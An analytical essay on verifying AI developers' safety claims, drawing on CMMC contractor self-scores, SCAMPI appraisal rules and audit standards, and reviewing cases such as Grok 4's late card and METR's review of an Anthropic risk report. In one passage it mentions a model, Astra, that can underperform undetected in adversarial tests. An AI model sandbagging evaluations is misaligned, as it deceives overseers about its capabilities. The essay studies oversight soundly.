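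The DoD Office of Inspector General blamed the department's contracting officers, who had not verified whether contractors complied even though the assessment rules already allowed them to require further checks. Outside findings can also be wrong. One senior research official in the department rejected a recommendation, saying the contractor had met the encryption requirements.

Contractors' own scores have risen steeply since then. Merrill Research surveys them for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) gives the results over several years:

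| Year | Average self-assessed score (maximum 110) | Share with high confidence in their score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | – |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

Contractors were surprisingly candid in their early scores. In 2022 the average contractor told the surveyors that its score was 135 points below perfect. At that time a contractor generally needed to have a score on file with the department, but the score did not have to be high, so contractors had little to lose by answering honestly.

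Contractors were less candid when asked only whether they complied. ExecutiveGov reports that in the 2025 survey, 69% claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, while 1% were fully prepared for certification. The compliance claims are hard to reconcile with an average score of 33. If 69% of the contractors had all 110 points, the rest would have to average about −138. More likely, many contractors counted a plan to meet a requirement as meeting it, which is much easier to do when claiming to be "compliant" than when calculating a point score.

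Another survey of defence contractors suggests that some people express confidence in a score they don't have. MeriTalk reports that 96% were confident their self-assessed score would hold up under review, but only 60% had a current one on file. At least 36% were therefore confident about a score they had not filed or had let lapse.

The Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification largely because it could not rely on self-assessment. The first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, still relies mainly on self-assessments. The second was to bring in outside assessors for many contractors. As that date approached, average scores rose, but the share of contractors with high confidence in them fell from 89% to 65%.

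The prospect of a visit probably made contractors check their own evidence more carefully. CyberSheath says contractors struggle to produce the evidence their executives need before signing. The company has a commercial interest in contractors feeling unprepared, so its figures deserve some caution.

Of the contractors in the 2026 survey who had already been through an outside assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt, according to MeriTalk. A 37% failure rate is high for this group, because they went early and 97% had paid for outside help to prepare. The failure rate would presumably be higher among contractors who had only filed a score, and even the 63% pass rate is self-reported.

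Larger numbers may not be available for some time. In July 2026 the department paused the programme before the second phase, and Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) attributes the pause to concern about the burden on small businesses. The DoD CIO, which runs the programme, says contractors must still protect the information, but for now most will go on assessing themselves.

Unlike these surveys and audits, one legal case lets us compare a contractor's own score with an outsider's score for the same systems. In January 2021 MorseCorp, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, filed a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct figure was −142. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* recounts that MorseCorp did not correct the score on file until June 2023, three months after a subpoena from the Department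 of Justice. The company later settled for $4.6 million.

The difference of 246 points is close to the largest the scale allows. This is a single case that became public because it was extreme, so it isn't evidence of a typical gap. The two dates matter more than the size of the difference. MorseCorp may have believed its score of 104 when it filed it, but from July 2022 it knew the score was wrong, and an outsider checking the government's database would have seen no change.

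### Where AI developers' practice has differed from their statements

Some AI developers have fallen short of what they said about their safety practices, but nobody has measured how large the gap usually is. Critics also often treat different kinds of cases as the same. For example, a developer that publishes a test report six weeks later than promised has broken a promise, but it has not lied about the tests.

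xAI's release of Grok 4 is a case of lateness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they carried them out. In February 2025 xAI published a draft, which applied only to future models, and said that a revised version would follow within three months. That deadline passed in May. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a system card.

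Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, replied that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had only his statement for six weeks, until xAI published a finished framework and a card with test results on 20 August. The card supports his statement that xAI ran tests, but it was published after the launch, so it cannot by itself show that xAI ran them beforehand.

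Google was also late, but it denied that it had broken a promise. In 2023 it had told the White House that it would publish a report with every significant new model. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model was generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

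OpenAI used a similar argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Each company relied on a word that it had left itself free to define. Outsiders can fairly say that people were using the models without the documents, but they would find it much harder to prove that either company broke its word.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as the first to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI violated California's SB 53 by not putting them in place.

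OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the safeguards as required only for a model that had High cyber capability and could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. The Midas Project's reading may well be more natural. But the two sides agreed on most of what OpenAI had done, so no test log or meeting record would have settled the dispute. To avoid it, OpenAI would have had to word the requirement more clearly before the release.

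Anthropic openly abandoned a commitment in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3 of the policy dropped the promise to do this regardless of what other developers did. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. People may reasonably think this a serious retreat, and anyone who had relied on the promise lost that assurance. But Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so it did not report falsely.

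Strictly false statements are harder to find. OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for Astra were false, but by mistake, and the company corrected them itself. A court has yet to decide the lawsuit that the state attorneys general brought against OpenAI.

We can't safely conclude that AI developers rarely make false statements about their internal work. Outsiders catch developers who are late or who weaken their commitments, because they can see launch dates and compare two versions of a policy. But the evidence against MorseCorp was a consultant's finding that stayed inside the company for months, and the scorecards would not reflect a similar document in an AI developer's files.

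### What widens or narrows the gap

How highly organisations rate themselves seems to depend a great deal on the reward for a high rating. At least three quarters of the self-assessed software sites gave themselves the lowest rating when the result was a private plan for improvement. A decade later, when high levels helped to win contracts, dozens of organisations advertised that they had reached the top level. Software practice improved over those years and the later organisations were different, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the cybersecurity scores fit the same pattern, with contractors reporting very poor results when a low score did them little harm.

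An AI developer's safety statements help sell its models, so they are much closer to the advertised levels of 2002 than to the private assessments of 1991. A developer's confidential risk review might be much franker than its system card, so an appraiser who could read only one should ask for the review.

Vague questions widen the gap even among people who are trying to be accurate. Of the 26 assessors in the SPICE survey, 22 thought that clear definitions of the practices had a high influence on reliability, while three thought the same about whether assessors were internal or external. In the aircraft study, El Emam and colleagues also found that agreement improved substantially for five of the 15 processes when they merged the four ratings into two. Assessors could often agree on whether a practice was broadly adequate, but not on whether it was "largely" or "fully" so.

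Some contractors overstated their security because they did not know what they had agreed to. In a survey by the National Defense Industrial Association, fewer than 60% of respondents had read the cybersecurity clause in their contracts, and half of those found it hard to understand. Leading AI developers wrote their own frameworks, so they can hardly claim not to know what is in them. But the employee who answers a grader's questionnaire may not be the one who runs the tests, and careful and careless developers alike are likely to answer yes to a question such as "do you test models before deployment?"

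The prospect of an outside check narrows the gap between reported and actual practice, provided that people expect the check to happen. Contracting officers had the authority to order assessments but did not use it, and contractors left basic protections undone. Confidence in self-scores dropped only when outside assessment was about to become routine. A check can also close the gap by improving the practice itself. In 2026, for the first time, at least four in ten contractors had adopted each of five key protections, and 63% had multifactor authentication.

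There is reason to be cautious about the audits that developers accepted in the White House accord, because staff have little reason to write their reports differently until an auditor has examined a developer's controls and reported a failure. Faked or staged records are a further problem once auditors arrive.

### Penalties for false statements

MorseCorp paid under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from people who knowingly submit false claims for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor cannot protect itself by refusing to check. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, which gives the people most likely to have seen the records a strong reason to come forward. According to Forensic Legibility, the Department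 of Justice announced seven cybersecurity settlements under the Act in 2025.

The Act applies to an AI developer only where federal money is involved, for instance if the developer misstated its safeguards to win a government contract. It does not cover what the developer tells the public in a system card.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about "catastrophic risk from its frontier models or ...". Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, are also prohibited from making such a statement "about its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". The law exempts statements "made in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

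To qualify for that exemption, a statement must be reasonable as well as made in good faith. A safety team might sincerely believe that every model had been through its tests, but a court might not think its statement reasonable if nobody had looked at the test records. A developer that wants the exemption's protection therefore has a reason to keep evidence for its statements, and outsiders have a reason to ask for it.

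The law's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, and only the state's attorney general can sue. MorseCorp, a far smaller company than any leading AI developer, paid more than four times that amount. The embarrassment of a lawsuit and the documents it would expose probably deter a developer with billions in revenue more than the fine does.

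Penalties also affect what developers are willing to promise. SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "may consider" to "will". The number of false statements could then fall while the frameworks become less useful. The law does little to prevent this, but it does make weakened commitments visible by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

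## Splitting a statement into claims and setting the evidence each needs

A developer's statement about safety usually contains several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. For example, "we test models for dangerous capabilities before release" could mean that the developer has a policy of testing, that it tested its latest model, that it tests every model, or that its tests would catch a dangerous capability. A developer that had only a policy could say this more or less honestly, and many readers would conclude that the tests work.

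### From having a policy to having one that works

It helps to write the claims out separately, from weakest to strongest, and to note what would prove each one false.

| Claim | Applied to testing | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The developer's written rules require tests for named capabilities before release. | The rules contain no such requirement, or let staff skip it. |
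| The developer has done it once | It ran those tests on one named model before that model's release. | The tests finished after the release. |
| The developer does it every time | It ran them on every model that the policy covers. | It released one covered model without them. |
| It works | The tests would reveal a dangerous capability if the model had one. | Someone finds a capability that the tests missed. |

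The stronger claims are harder to support, and outsiders soon run out of evidence for them. A published framework is enough to show that a policy exists, and most of what SaferAI grades is at this level. A system card can support the claim that a developer tested one model. To show that it tests every model, the developer would have to supply a complete list of its models, with a test record for each. A stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones, though. A developer may test every model out of habit without a written policy, and a test can be good even if the developer runs it on only half its models.

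The claim's terms also need to be defined before anyone looks for evidence. A developer can truthfully say it tested a model "before release" even if thousands of its employees were already using it. Google's use of "experimental" and OpenAI's use of "frontier" in 2025 were similarly open to interpretation. A checkable version might read: "Before anyone outside the company could use a model, we completed the biological and cyber tests listed in our framework."

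In fairness, a reader should ask the developer which meaning it intended rather than assume the strictest one and accuse the developer of falling short. If the developer won't choose, the reader can reasonably give it credit for the weakest meaning.

### Promises about things that have not happened

Frameworks also contain promises of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will pause". Until a model reaches the threshold, no record can show whether the developer will keep such a promise.

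Software appraisers faced a milder version of this problem when a project had not yet reached the stage at which a practice applied. The Software Engineering Institute told appraisal teams to leave such projects out when they rated that practice. A pledge to pause is not yet due, so it should likewise count as neither a practice nor a failure.

A software project could not rewrite the list of practices while it waited, but an AI developer can rewrite its own framework. In July 2026, Axios reported that reviewers for the AI Safety Index had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute that publishes the index has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, but a sceptical reader can check this finding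 by comparing the old and new policies, if someone kept the old ones.

Anthropic's change is the clearest. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The company argues that stopping alone would not help anyone. This is a serious reason, because a pause by a careful developer might let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so an outsider could have guessed then that the promise would come under pressure once keeping it seemed likely to put the company at a disadvantage.

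The change also makes the promise harder to check. An appraiser could have tested the old version against Anthropic's records of its own models and safeguards. If a pause depends partly on what competitors are doing, the appraiser also needs evidence about them and a way to resolve any disagreement with Anthropic over what that evidence shows.

Some claims about a pledge can be checked today. An appraiser can ask whether the developer measures what is supposed to trigger the pause, who decides that the threshold has been reached, and whether staff have ever practised stopping a training run. The appraiser can also check how often the wording has changed and whether the changes made the pledge stronger or weaker. These claims are all about the present, so they fit in the table above.

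A conditional pledge can be checked like an ordinary claim once its condition is met. OpenAI's promise of stronger safeguards during development took effect when Astra reached the Critical level, and the company's admission about the paused workloads is direct evidence of how well it kept that promise. No comparable evidence could have existed a year earlier, because the promise did not yet apply.

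### What SCAMPI accepts as evidence

The most developed rules for matching evidence to claims come from SCAMPI, the standard method for appraisals that lead to a maturity rating. Teams use it to compare an organisation's practices with those in CMMI, the successor to the Capability Maturity Model. The Software Engineering Institute based the 2001 version on the idea that carrying out a practice leaves "footprints", which it divided into direct artifacts, indirect artifacts and affirmations.

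Its own example is a work breakdown structure, a list of the tasks that make up a project. The direct artifact is the list, with its revision history. Indirect artifacts include minutes of meetings at which staff used the list to estimate costs. The team gets the affirmation by asking staff how they use the list. Indirect artifacts are most useful when a document exists but nobody can tell where it came from, who worked on it or whether anyone uses it.

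For each practice on each project it examines, the appraisal team must verify that the direct artifact is appropriate, then find at least one indirect artifact or affirmation that corroborates it. The Software Engineering Institute's (2006) requirements for appraisal methods define corroboration as evidence from at least two sources, one of which must reflect "work actually being done". A policy and a presentation about the policy would fail this test because neither is produced by doing the work. Much of what AI developers publish is similar, such as a framework and a blog post that summarises it.

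The appraisal team had to find the evidence itself under the method that SCAMPI replaced. SCAMPI requires the organisation to supply a table linking each practice to its records, and the team then verifies those records. InformIT's *New Aspects of the CMMI SCAMPI Method* gives two reasons for the change: CMMI was so large that searching for evidence would have taken too long, and some people suspected that different teams were reaching different conclusions about the same organisation.

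Appraisers of AI developers' reports should copy this arrangement. A developer knows where its test records are and an outsider does not, so appraisers can reasonably expect the developer to produce a test record for each claim. But the developer then chooses what appraisers see first, so they also need rules for drawing their own sample.

### What an affirmation earns by itself

The team gives each practice one of four ratings on each project:

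| Rating | Direct artifact | Other evidence | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Present and appropriate | At least one indirect artifact or affirmation | None that is substantial |
| Largely implemented | Present and appropriate | At least one indirect artifact or affirmation | One or more |
| Partially implemented | Absent or inadequate | Artifacts or affirmations suggest that some aspects are in place | Documented by the team |
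| Not implemented | Any other situation | Any other situation | Any other situation |

A practice supported only by affirmation can be rated "partially implemented" at most. Even if the whole staff describes it convincingly, the rating cannot be higher if they cannot show what the practice is meant to produce.

This seems about right for AI developers as well. It is stricter than the transparency index, which gives full marks for a statement, but it still gives some credit to a company whose staff describe a practice in detail. If the partial rating stands for the organisation as a whole, the team must report at least one weakness in the practice, and if there are enough weaknesses, the organisation fails the goal that the practice serves.

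Read literally, the table rates a good direct artifact with no corroboration as "not implemented", because it fits none of the top three rows. Oddly, that is a lower rating than a bare affirmation gets. The institute presumably expected teams to look for the missing corroboration. Still, there is some sense in distrusting a test report that nobody in the company can explain, because someone may have written it for the appraisers.

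Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2007), a blog by the lead appraiser Jeff Dalton, simplifies the rule further. It says "fully implemented" requires a direct artifact, either an indirect artifact or an affirmation, and no weakness. Under the official wording that the blog quotes, any weakness ruled out the top rating, whereas the 2001 text had allowed minor ones.

The rules for combining projects are looser. If every project has the same rating, the organisation gets that rating, and a mixture of "fully" and "largely" gives "largely". If at least one project is "partially implemented" and none is worse, the team may choose "largely" or "partially". Even if one project is "not implemented", the team can rate the organisation "largely".

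That may be tolerable for project planning, where one badly planned project does limited damage. It is too lenient for the claim that a developer tests every model, because the one untested model could be the dangerous one. An AI appraiser should publish each model's rating as well as the combined one. Software appraisal has moved a little in this direction. CMMI Institute's *Sampled Project and Organizational Support Function Characterizations* explains that team leaders must now submit more detailed project-level ratings, though only to the institute and not to the public.

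### Why only a class A appraisal gives a rating

A full appraisal is expensive. The 2001 method allows about three months, including planning. The institute therefore defined three classes, with lighter rules for organisations that only want to know how they are doing:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Whether practices are established across the organisation | Whether projects use them | Whether the planned approach fits the model |
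| Sources | Documents and interviews | Documents and interviews | Documents or interviews |
| Corroboration | Required | Required | Optional |
| Coverage of the whole organisational unit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Smallest team | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rating | Required | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The first row comes from Hayes, Miluk and colleagues (2005), in *Handbook for Conducting Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI)*. They recommend starting with a class C appraisal, then doing class B and finally class A. In one pilot, an organisation moving to CMMI had a class C team compare its proposed processes with the model. In the recommended order, a class B team would later check whether projects were using such processes. One qualified person can finish a narrow class C appraisal in a day.

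The sequence of classes matches the first three claims about testing quite closely: a policy exists, the developer has applied it, and the developer applies it throughout. None of the classes is designed to show that a practice achieves its purpose. Hayes and colleagues warn that the colour-coded results of class B and C appraisals are not valid predictors of future success, and that poor implementation can make an effective approach useless.

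Class B uses the same kinds of evidence as class A and also requires corroboration, so it gives no rating mainly because of its coverage, not the quality of each piece of evidence. A maturity level invites comparison between whole organisations, but a class B team may have examined only part of one. The Software Engineering Institute's *A Family of SCAMPI Appraisal Methods* (2003) cautions that the process of "one stellar project may be misleading". Similarly, excellent records for one AI model are not enough to justify a grade for its developer.

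By these standards, the public scorecards of AI developers are at best class C appraisals. The graders read documents, and the Future of Life Institute adds a written survey, but none of them interviews the people who run the tests. Software appraisers would not have let them issue ratings. That rule would be too strict for public graders, whose scores are useful for comparing what developers publish, but a C+ from such a grader is a much weaker finding than a maturity level.

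### What later versions changed

The Software Engineering Institute's *SCAMPI Version 1.2 Updates* (2006) lists several changes that made ratings harder to misuse. A rating could last at most three years. The appraisal team had to finish its examination within 90 days and sign the final findings. The published statement of results had to name the projects included and excluded, and the lead appraiser had to affirm that the selection was representative. The sponsor, who commissions the appraisal, had to vouch for the statement's accuracy and authorise the institute to audit it.

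These rules partly fix the problems of 2002, when buyers could not tell which part of a contractor had earned its Level 5 rating or how long ago. Three years would be far too long for AI developers, but a list of included and excluded models would be valuable in any AI audit report.

Version 1.2 also stopped requiring questionnaires, although the first method, nineteen years earlier, had consisted largely of one. Only documents and interviews remained compulsory. The new version replaced "face-to-face" interviews with "oral" ones and added guidance on conducting them remotely.

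Version 1.3, released in 2011, removed the distinction between direct and indirect artifacts from the rules. The CMMI Institute, which now maintains the method, describes evidence simply as "artifacts and/or affirmations". Dalton explains in Ask the CMMI Appraiser's *I hear that the new version of CMMI says we can ignore* (2011) that some people consulted found the categories confusing and the cataloguing burdensome. He insists that little has changed, because a good appraiser still wants to see both the finished plan and the emails showing how people produced it.

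Dalton is only one appraiser, and a company in a hurry could read the new wording more leniently. Appraisers must still hear from people as well as read documents. CMMI Institute's *Coverage Rule 1 for Basic Units* requires both artifacts and affirmations from at least one unit in each group of similar units.

The older distinction is worth keeping for AI developers. Cataloguing was a burden because CMMI contains so many practices, but an appraiser checking only twenty claims won't have that problem. By-products such as emails and calendar entries are also harder to invent afterwards than a single polished report, as Humphrey argued about minutes and approvals.

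### The same rule in financial auditing

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company's managers assure them that its controls work. The Center for Audit Quality, an American body that represents auditors, says that "reliance on inquiry of management alone is not sufficient" for judging how well a control works (CAQ (2019)). The US rules on audit evidence are in *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

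Regulators can fault auditors who ignore the rule. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the American securities regulator, the SEC, lists "only performing inquiries" among the failings of auditors who should have been looking for fraud.

The CAQ guidance also states that checking that someone signed off a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. The auditor needs to see what the reviewer looked at, which differences they investigated and what they concluded. AI developers often describe their safeguards in terms of approval by a committee or a senior executive. A signed release form would show that somebody approved the model, but an appraiser would still need to know which results that person had seen and whether they had questioned any.

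Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, an earlier numbering of the same standard, observation is evidence only for the moment when it takes place. An auditor who watches a developer run one evaluation learns that the developer can run it, not that it did so for the previous model. Under the standard, a company's internal records are also only as reliable as the controls over how it produces them, so an editable spreadsheet of test scores should count for less than a log that staff cannot alter.

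Software appraisers and financial auditors largely agree on how much weight to give an organisation's statements about itself. SCAMPI allows a little more weight, since it has a rating for practices that rest on affirmation, while an auditor who has only asked questions cannot conclude that a control works.

Both sets of rules developed around documents that people wrote, and auditors are now updating theirs. The IAASB (2026), which sets international auditing standards, is taking comments until 15 December 2026 on its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*. The revisions respond to new technology and include a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment". The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, which is probably wise, but an AI appraiser will still have to work out how to apply those principles to an evaluation log.

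### Testing before release, worked through

Suppose a developer released three models this year and is training a fourth. It says it tests models for dangerous capabilities before release. After discussion, it agrees that this means completing the biological and cyber tests in its framework before anyone outside the company can use the model.

The claim that a policy exists is easy to check, because the policy is on the developer's website. An appraiser would still ask the testers which document they work from, in case it differs from the published one.

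For the claims about practice, the appraiser asks for evidence on each model and applies the 2001 ratings:

| Model | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Both sets of results, dated before release, and minutes of the meeting that used them to approve it | Fully implemented |
| Summer | The same kinds of record, but two of the cyber tests are missing | Largely implemented, if the team finds the results adequate overall |
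| Autumn | The head of safety's statement that the tests took place | Partially implemented at most |
| In training | None due yet | Left out |

The spring model's records show that the developer has tested a model fully once. They don't show that it does so every time, because two tests are missing for the summer model and nobody has produced results for the autumn model. Under SCAMPI's rules for combining projects, the team could still rate the developer "largely implemented". It would be more useful to report that the developer tested one model fully and another with gaps, and says that it tested the third.

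xAI's Grok 4 was in the position of the autumn model for six weeks in 2025, when outsiders had only an adviser's word for the tests. The results that xAI then published were close to a direct artifact, but an appraiser would also need the dates of the tests to support the word "before".

None of these records can show that the tests work, because a developer could keep perfect logs of tests that are too easy to reveal anything. The appraiser might ask whether the tests detect the capability in a model already known to have it, or whether anyone has found a capability after release that the tests missed. Astra can underperform undetected in adversarial tests, which is another reason to keep this claim separate. The records to request depend on the practice.

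### Paperwork and compulsory interviews

People who worked under these rules complained that the rules rewarded paperwork. Byrnes and McGarry (2011), in *Increasing efficiency and saving costs with new SCAMPI approaches*, describe the appraisals of a contractor with more than 600 staff that builds naval combat systems. Byrnes led the 2011 appraisal and McGarry ran the company's process work. They say the company had responded to all-or-nothing evidence rules with "the kitchen sink", and that its inventories of evidence "got in the way of seeing how work really gets done".

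They also objected to examining practices one at a time, because it separated activities that belonged together. The same objection applies equally to splitting a safety statement into claims. An appraiser who collects one document for the test, one for the decision and one for the safeguards may not notice that the decision came before the results.

Their remedy was to arrange the records as "threads", each following one piece of work over time, with links to the documents. Byrnes and McGarry report that between 2008 and 2011 staff effort on the appraisals fell by 25% and the cost by 9%, while the share of staff covered rose from 50% to 81%. Both had an interest in the result, but the idea is a good one for AI. A thread for one model would run from the test plan to the results, the release decision and any safeguards the developer added because of the results.

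The organizations responsible for the method accepted part of the complaint about cost. In slides from Carnegie Mellon (2005), which housed the institute, they conceded that the extra preparation had often made appraisals less efficient overall. The CMMI Institute also warns that gathering large amounts of evidence in advance can bring diminishing returns.

More worryingly, an organisation may produce the right documents without doing the work. The Software Engineering Institute required interviews in every SCAMPI appraisal so that the team could check whether the documents matched what people did and would not rate a practice on artifacts alone.

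The rules for interviews encourage frankness. At least two appraisers must attend, and they talk to the people who do the work as well as to managers. The guidance is to avoid interviewing a manager and a direct subordinate together. Only the appraisal team may see the notes, which its members typically destroy at the end. Open questions work best. According to the institute's 2003 slides, yes-or-no questions "don't pay off". A tester will find it harder to bluff when explaining why a result changed between two drafts than when only confirming that testing took place.

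However, the team can satisfy the requirement by hearing about every practice on at least one project, or about half of the practices under each goal on every project. Under the second option, it may never ask anyone about some practices. Two documents, a direct and an indirect artifact, are then enough to earn those practices the top rating, "fully implemented". Interviews can also mislead, as O'Connell found when contractors coached their staff.

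If the list of AI safety claims is short, an appraiser can get the missing evidence by interviewing someone about every claim, but getting access to those people is harder. A company's written answer to a survey, which its lawyers may have edited, is a poor substitute for a private conversation with the person who ran the tests. Public graders have no power to demand such interviews, but the auditors under the White House accord could make them a condition of taking the job. If a developer offers the auditors only documents, they should say so in their report and give no rating.

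## Documents that can verify each kind of safety practice

An appraiser needs different records to check whether a developer tests its models than to check whether its staff can safely raise concerns. The table below applies SCAMPI's kinds of evidence to eight practices that AI developers commonly report. The Software Engineering Institute wanted evidence to rest on "observation, measurement, or test", so the table lists policies only where they are part of the practice itself.

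| Practice | Direct artifact | Indirect artifact | Whom to interview | What the set still cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Dated test plan, and raw results for the version released | Computing records for the test runs, messages about odd results | The people who ran the tests | Whether the tests would reveal a capability the model has |
| Outside testing before release | The tester's own full report | The contract, and access logs with dates and model version | The outside testers, with nobody from the developer present | What they would have found with more time or access |
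| Misuse safeguards | Settings of the filters in the live product, results of attacks on them | Queue of alerts, records of banned accounts | Staff who review the alerts | Misuse that nobody has detected |
| Release decisions | Signed decision, with any conditions | Minutes, and the papers members received | The person who signed, and a member who had doubts | Whether the results could have changed the decision |
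| Internal use of models | Dated approval for internal use, monitoring logs | Access records, alerts sent to staff on call | Engineers who use the model every day | Use outside the monitored systems |
| Protection of model weights | List of who can reach the weights, report of a simulated break-in | Requests to grant or remove access | Security engineers, and a researcher who needs the weights | A theft that left no trace |
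| Incident handling | Full incident register, with a timeline for each | Alerts, chat messages, later changes to the code | Whoever first noticed the problem | Incidents that nobody noticed or logged |
| Whistleblower protection | Policy, employment and exit contracts, case files without names | Updates to people who reported, board papers | Former staff, and people who have raised concerns | Concerns that staff were afraid to raise |

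Most of the documents that directly record a safety practice should already exist, so a developer that asks for three weeks to prepare its incident register has probably not been keeping one.

One record can support two claims and belong in a different column for each. Minutes of a release meeting, for example, are the direct record of the group's review, but only a by-product of the decision and of the tests the group discussed. An appraiser therefore has to identify the claim being checked before assigning a document to a column.

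Misuse safeguards are the easiest practice for outsiders to check, since anyone can attack a released product. Internal use, incidents and whistleblowing are much harder to check, because the events happen inside the company and the people who know about them work there. Release decisions are also difficult, because the paperwork can be complete even when executives had already made the decision. Developers now publish or file some documents that are relevant to these practices, but few of them are the records listed in the table.

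### What a system card settles

In the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says that users can choose which websites the coding agent may reach in each project. Any customer can check this by blocking a site and asking the agent to visit it. The card also describes the model's safety training. Outsiders can test how the model behaves, but they cannot see how OpenAI trained it, so they cannot confirm that description.

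OpenAI also said it had used the card to clarify the disputed wording in its safety framework (Fortune, 2026). The card therefore both reported on the safeguards and contained the interpretation of the rule under which OpenAI did not need some of them. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for writing the standards by which they are judged, and this is a fair example.

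The card verifies that OpenAI held this reading on the day of release, so the company did not invent it after the complaint. But it cannot show that the safety staff had the same reading when they decided which safeguards to build. For that, an appraiser would want a memo or message from before the decision.

System cards are generally good evidence of what a developer told the public, and when. They are fair evidence of testing, particularly if they give scores that others can try to reproduce. But readers have only the developer's word on who saw the results, whether the tests finished before release and whether the company followed its framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

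A card's description of outside testing is usually the developer's summary of the testers' work, so the appraiser should ask the testers for their own report. If the contract prevents them from sharing it, the appraiser should say so.

### A risk report and its outside reviewer

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows how much a reviewer with private access can add. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked this ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

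The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

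Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, along with the fact that it followed up with them. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question, which the public could not have known. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

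In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had in effect counted a missing response as a "no". It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The error is small, and one answer out of 16 would not settle the matter. But no one could have found it from published documents alone, and a grader relying on them would have recorded a unanimous result.

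The survey had a worse problem, which METR could see only because it had the questions. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%". Even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would have been compatible with a 49% chance, which isn't "very low". The introduction also described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do.

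Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of those conversations.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. It based its own view on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on.

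METR also assessed the steps of the argument separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to conclude that the risk from automated research was low. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up dangerously. Anyone who judges a risk report as a single claim will miss a weak step like this.

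The review verifies that Anthropic asked its staff certain questions, and that its public summary was broadly consistent with what it told METR in private. It doesn't verify the individual answers, since METR does not mention seeing the completed forms. METR also limits its conclusions to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and specifically excludes Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the review. That is to its credit, given how critical the review was. Because the company had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, people could at least have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow the developer only to redact sensitive information.

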